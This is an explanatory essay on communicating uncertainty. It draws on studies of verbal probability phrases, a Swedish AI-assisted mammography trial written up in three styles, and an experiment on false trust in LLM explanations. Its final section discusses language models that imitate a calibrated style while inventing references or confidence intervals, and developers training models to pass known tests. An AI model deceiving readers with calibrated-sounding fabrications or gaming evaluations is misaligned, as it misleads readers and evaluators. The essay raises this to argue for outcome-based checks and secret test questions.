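A writer who follows a scale exactly can still mislead readers who don't know it. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested IPCC sentences on 25 samples of people in 24 countries. One sentence called it "very likely" that heatwaves would become more frequent, which for the IPCC means a chance of at least 90%. According to Fordham University, the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%. If such claims came true 95% of the time, these readers would underestimate their likelihood by about 25 percentage points.

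*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), reports that people in this research generally underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. In an older CIA survey, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant but not on "possible" or "might", and the policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than the analysts.

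Numbers help if readers see them without looking for them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw the official range in brackets after each phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Another could see it by moving the mouse over the phrase, a third could open a table, and a fourth saw only words. The researchers mainly measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, for example, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

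Correspondence with the official meaning averaged 66% with brackets and 32% with words alone. The table and the mouse-over display did not substantially improve it. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants opened a linked table only one time in eight. Ding's participants similarly rarely looked at where a citation led.

Plain explanations may also work better than standard phrases. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) gave people in the United States and Norway summaries of a trial on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Some summaries described the overall uncertainty in plain language, some used GRADE's wording, and some did neither.

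| Country | No explicit wording | GRADE wording | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 33% | 37% |
| Norway | 42% | 42% | 53% |

The figures measure how many people correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was. Plain language also roughly doubled the odds of recognising that the evidence was insufficient, while the result for GRADE's wording was inconclusive. Adding a margin of error helped people understand the statistical uncertainty, but only 21% to 36% of them understood it, depending on the version. A calibrated style can therefore reduce misunderstanding, but much of it remains.

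### One trial in three styles

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each woman's images in the group screened without AI. In the other group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read the images and helped them spot cancers.

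| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Interval cancers*, those diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common with AI. The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply about 82 with AI and 93 without. If AI had no effect, about 41% of trials like this one would show a gap at least this large. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

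News reports went further. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that findings "suggest" AI "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%", but used the same word for the much firmer result on detection. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* said the trial was the first to show AI improving the outcomes of patients with breast cancer, although the trial's abstract reports nothing about survival or recovery.

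An overstated version in a scholarly register might read:

> Artificial intelligence has revolutionised oncological surveillance. In a landmark randomised trial, Gommers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated that AI raises mammographic sensitivity to 80.5% and reduces interval carcinoma incidence by 12%, thereby saving lives. A growing body of research confirms that AI now clearly outperforms radiologists.

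An overcautious version avoids these errors by saying almost nothing:

> AI may help with breast cancer screening. Some research suggests benefits, but results may vary between settings, and further research is needed.

A calibrated version could be:

> In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms were equally common. This is good evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers at screening. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but this could easily be chance, because the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. These figures come from the abstract of Gommers and colleagues (2026), which does not include survival results.

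The table explains the changes from the overstated version:

| Overstated wording | Problem | Calibrated version |
|---|---|---|
| "revolutionised oncological surveillance" | The technical term adds only tone, and one trial can't show a revolution | Omits it |
| "raises mammographic sensitivity to 80.5%" | Readers don't learn what the rate was without AI, and many won't know what "sensitivity" means | Explains the measure and gives both rates |
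| "reduces interval carcinoma incidence by 12%" | The difference may be chance, and "carcinoma incidence" is needlessly obscure | Keeps the useful term "interval cancers", defines it and gives the range |
| "thereby saving lives" | The citation doesn't support this | Notes that the abstract has nothing on survival |
| "A growing body of research confirms" | Readers have no source to look up | Omits it |
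| "AI now clearly outperforms radiologists" | Radiologists read the images in both groups | Compares radiologists with and without AI |

The calibrated version states the detection rates without a hedge because they were measured in the trial. The wider claim that AI helps radiologists is less certain, so the passage says there is "good evidence" for it, not proof. The passage also gives a reason for its doubt about interval cancers and says how large that doubt is, so the hedge isn't there only to sound cautious.

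"Find more cancers at screening" is also deliberately narrow. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening caught, so the published rates imply that it caught about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Screening with AI caught nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Readers would not learn this from a passage that said AI "prevents missed cancers."

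The overcautious version would fit almost any new medical technology, and it leaves out the trial's clearest result. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* examined 4,360 summaries written for the public and found that 80% had no conclusive message. Many of the underlying reviews probably had too little evidence for a conclusion, so this doesn't mean 80% of the summaries were too cautious.

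A cautious writer can also overstate the result by saying that "AI had no effect on interval cancers." A result that could be due to chance doesn't show that there is no effect, and Santesso and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The trial mainly tested whether AI made interval cancers more than 20% more common. The upper limit of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so the trial gives fairly good evidence against an increase of more than 20%.

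### Arguments for and against an answer

The calibrated passage gives readers reasons for doubt as well as for belief. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested in a study from May 2026 whether this helps people catch wrong answers. High school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, half of which the AI had got wrong. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of five groups had 25 people and saw something different beside the answers:

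| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Arguments on both sides made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only format that had both effects, though by their figures the summaries did too, to a smaller extent. *False trust*, their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 40.9% with arguments on both sides, 43.9% with one-sided arguments and 47.3% with no explanation.

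These differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between 46.9% and 58.0% is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. The arguments against were also sometimes weak. For one correct answer to a calculus problem, the AI listed mistakes someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong, but didn't identify any in the solution. That is close to a performed hedge, although it may still have made people think more carefully.

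### Confident answers and tired readers

People may prefer confident answers. In the same experiment, they rated one-sided arguments helpful more often than two-sided ones, even though they accepted more wrong answers when given one-sided arguments. These ratings, like the lower trust in AI search results with highlighted uncertainty, give companies a commercial reason to avoid calibrated answers. But the ratings don't show that confident answers serve readers better, and 72.4% is still a large majority. Calibrated answers can also be confident when the evidence is strong, as in the sentence about detection rates.

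Qualifications can tire readers too. The calibrated passage is about twice as long as the overstated one, and a whole page like it would be slow to read. The extra length might even do harm. Petridis and colleagues cite research in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, whether or not the answers were accurate.

It is best to qualify only the claims that could affect a reader's decision. A woman deciding whether to attend screening needs to know that the 12% may be due to chance, but she doesn't need a margin of error on her age group's average. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* suggests opening with a clear statement about the quality of the evidence, since a warning at the end may come too late to change what people think. A short range in brackets adds only a few words, and in Wintle's experiment it helped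 readers far more than a link did.

### Imitating a calibrated style

A more serious objection is that language models can imitate calibrated style as easily as any other. A model that can invent a reference can also invent a confidence interval, a limitation or a remark that the abstract doesn't report survival. If developers rewarded models for sounding calibrated, judges who couldn't check the answers would again be rewarding style rather than accuracy.

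Suppose two chatbots both attach "90% likely" to many of their claims. The first is right about 90% of those claims and the second about 60%. Their prose is identical, so a reader with one answer from each can't tell them apart. Even checking one claim helps little, because the second chatbot is usually right as well. A longer record separates them:

| Claims checked | Pass mark | Calibrated chatbot passes | Imitator passes |
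|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 right | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 9 right | 74% | 5% |
| 100 | 80 right | Almost always | Almost never |

The figures are calculated for independent claims. They show why only checks against outcomes can make a style informative. Both chatbots can write "90%" equally easily, but it is much harder for the imitator to be right nine times in ten. Once someone records how often each chatbot is right and readers or buyers can see the results, the imitator has to become more accurate or lower its stated confidence, and either change makes its words more informative.

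Calibrated wording makes such checks possible. Readers can compare "80.5%, compared with 73.8%" with the trial's abstract, or count how many "90% likely" claims came true, but they have no way to score "a complex and evolving picture". An imitator who writes precisely is therefore more likely to be exposed, if someone checks. Most readers don't, so the checking falls mainly to independent testers, journals and organisations that buy AI systems.

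A good record also applies only to the version of the model tested and to questions like the ones asked. Liu and Cohan found that the meaning of a phrase in a model's answers could shift between sets of questions, so good calibration on trivia is weak evidence of good calibration on drug trials. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test, which is a reason to keep some questions secret and replace them often. Some claims take years to check. Testers can check today whether a chatbot reported the Swedish trial correctly, but they can't score a claim that AI screening saves lives until researchers have followed the women for much longer.
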